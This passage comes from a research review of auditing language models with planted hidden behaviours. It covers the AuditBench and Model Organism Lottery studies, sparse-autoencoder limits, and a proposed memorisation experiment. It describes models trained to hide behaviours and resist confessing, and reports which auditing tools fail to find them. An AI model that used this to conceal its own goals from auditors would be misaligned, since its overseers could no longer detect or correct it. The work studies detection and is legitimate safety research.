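*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a more varied test made up of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country's interests. Some models learned the behaviour from documents describing it and others from example conversations. All then received one of two kinds of further training to stop them confessing. An investigating agent used different tools to identify each behaviour.

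The agent's success depended strongly on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all tools, the agent identified 51.3 per cent of behaviours in the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents, and 22.2 per cent in the hardest, which were trained on conversations. In the easiest group, tools that use activations raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. In both groups with the stronger training against confession, the same tools reduced it by about 4 percentage points. The best tools overall used another language model to write varied prompts, without using the internals of the model being tested.

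These results support the warning about relying on one kind of model organism, but not necessarily the explanation based on narrow data. Half of the example conversations were on general subjects, so the models trained on them, which were harder to investigate, also saw more varied data. But the documents and conversations also differed in format and quantity. Models trained on documents were easier to investigate even by prompting alone, so the difference was not confined to their activations. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that all their models were narrowly fine-tuned and may be easier to investigate than models that acquired their faults naturally.

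*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* found a similar difference when it compared these models' weights before and after fine-tuning. Keeping only the largest component of the weight change revealed many behaviours in models trained on documents, but gave results near the baseline for models trained on conversations.

A more direct test has to hold the strength of the behaviour constant. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) adjusted the training of 61 model organisms, each with about a billion parameters, so that those with the same planted behaviour showed it about equally often. The three behaviours were false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. Readability still varied greatly with the training method.

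Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make the behaviour harder to detect. The researchers used activation oracles, language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. In eight comparisons with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in, the oracles' accuracy fell substantially in two, rose in two and changed little in four. This conflicts with the earlier result, though the studies relied mainly on different tools. Mixing did tend to reduce readability with the logit lens, which converts activations directly into token scores. Some of the unrelated data contained many duplicates, so it was less varied than intended.

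Two other changes had clearer effects. Models were often harder to interpret when the researchers built the behaviour into a normal stage of training instead of adding it afterwards. Models that learned the behaviour by imitating another model organism were harder still, with oracle accuracy averaging 16.3 per cent, compared with 41.1 per cent for directly trained models. The imitators also trained on data made to teach a single behaviour, so narrow training alone does not guarantee a readable trace. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained models may be easier to interpret partly because their training data is unnaturally written, whereas an imitator learns from its teacher's more ordinary style.

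In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained medical models to favour certain answers for patients of a particular sex, age or race. This narrow training also left no obvious trace. Even with no unrelated data mixed in, the activation differences revealed almost nothing about the bias. This is probably because the training included similar cases without the relevant patient characteristic, where the correct response was the original answer, so always representing the bias would not have helped with those cases.

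Wang and colleagues also asked whether damage from fine-tuning makes model organisms easier to interpret. Among 19 models from the *Lottery* collection, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Among the medical models, the better-preserved ones revealed more about a racial bias but less about a sex bias. These are only correlations, but they make it unlikely that damage or overfitting always makes a model easier to interpret. Wang and colleagues advise against routinely mixing in conversational data, because it changed the style of their models' reasoning.

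### Can sparse autoencoders recognise a stored example?

A researcher examining an ordinary model may want to know whether a direction represents a general feature or one memorised example. Researchers often find such directions with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a few active components at a time.

Given a list of activations x, its encoder calculates a much longer list of numbers, z, most of which are zero. Its decoder then adds up the corresponding directions:

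x̂ = Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ

Here dⱼ is a learned direction and zⱼ is its strength, which researchers call a latent. Leaving out constant terms, a common version minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

as *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) explains. The left-hand term penalises errors in reconstruction, and the other term penalises using many latents at once. Researchers then try to describe each latent by looking at the texts that activate it.

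This objective does not distinguish data-point features from generalising ones. If a toy network has stored 30 examples at the corners of a polygon, an autoencoder with 30 latents could assign one latent to each example and reconstruct every hidden vector almost perfectly with a single active latent. These latents would look like an excellent set of features by the usual measures.

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) describes a similar worst case, which it calls an overfitting dictionary. The task uses sentences containing two names, which vary in role and order. With 100 possible names for each role and two possible orders, about 200 latents could represent the names and the order separately. An overfitting dictionary would instead have about 20,000 latents, one for every combination. Each would be perfectly sparse, but none would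 show how the sentences are related.

The autoencoder can also memorise its own training data. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) found that autoencoders become organised around the most common short token sequences, which they reconstruct more accurately and with fewer active latents. A latent for a phrase may therefore exist because the phrase was common in the autoencoder's training data, even if the language model had not memorised it.

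The usual checks do not settle the question. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing reconstruction on activations that the autoencoder did not train on, and warns that an autoencoder does not reveal a unique set of true features. Such tests can detect an overfitted autoencoder, but the language model may still have trained on the texts that produced those activations. Automated scores for how well people or models can describe a latent are also insufficient, because they do not distinguish trained transformers from random ones, which have neither learned general features nor memorised text (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). Curvature-based weight components have a related weakness, since rare general skills can look like memorised text.

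Results on model organisms are mixed. Sparse autoencoders gave little overall benefit in *AuditBench*, although they raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16 for one model that opposed AI regulation. Szablewski and colleagues left sparse autoencoders out of their main results because they found so little valid signal from them. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) had better results with a specialised version that compares two models and looks for latents that fine-tuning has changed. It found latents that affected the trained behaviour in all ten of its model organisms, and no convincing ones when the two models were identical. But a latent for a planted behaviour is meant to be active in many situations, so finding one does not test whether the method can recognise a single stored example.

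There appears to be no published study that directly tests whether sparse autoencoders can tell data-point features from generalising ones.

### A test with unseen examples and controlled repetition

Such a test needs patterns that the language model could not have already learned. Researchers could, for example, invent an airline whose announcements always mention the weather before the gate, and write many announcements that follow this rule but differ in their other details. They would keep some out of training. They could then train several copies of a model, each on the same total number of announcements, but vary how many of those announcements were distinct.

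| Different announcements | Copies of each | Total shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 1 | 64 |
| 16 | 4 | 64 |
| 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 1 | 64 | 64 |

The pattern appears 64 times in every row, so any difference between the models must come from variety and repetition, not from how often the pattern occurred. The experiment would need many invented patterns, since the results for a single pattern could depend on its wording.

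After training, the researchers would compare how strongly each latent responds to announcements the model has seen and to unseen ones with the same pattern. A latent whose activation averages 5 on the seen announcements and 4.5 on the unseen ones would probably represent the pattern, while one that averages 5 and 0.2 would probably represent particular announcements. If autoencoders can separate the two kinds of feature, latents that respond only to seen announcements should become more common further down the table.

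The researchers should train the autoencoder on data that contains each announcement only once, including the unseen ones, so that the repeated text gets no extra weight. They should also run the same analysis on a copy of the model that never trained on the announcements. As with Hobbhahn's untrained MNIST network, anything that also appears in this control cannot be evidence of memorisation.

Finally, they could switch off each candidate latent. Removing a true data-point feature should make the model worse at reproducing the corresponding announcement but have little effect on its predictions for unseen ones. If no single latent passed this test, the model might have spread each announcement over many latents, or the autoencoder might have missed the feature. Running the same procedure on the toy network, where the stored examples are known, would help show whether the autoencoder had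 failed or the model had no data-point features.
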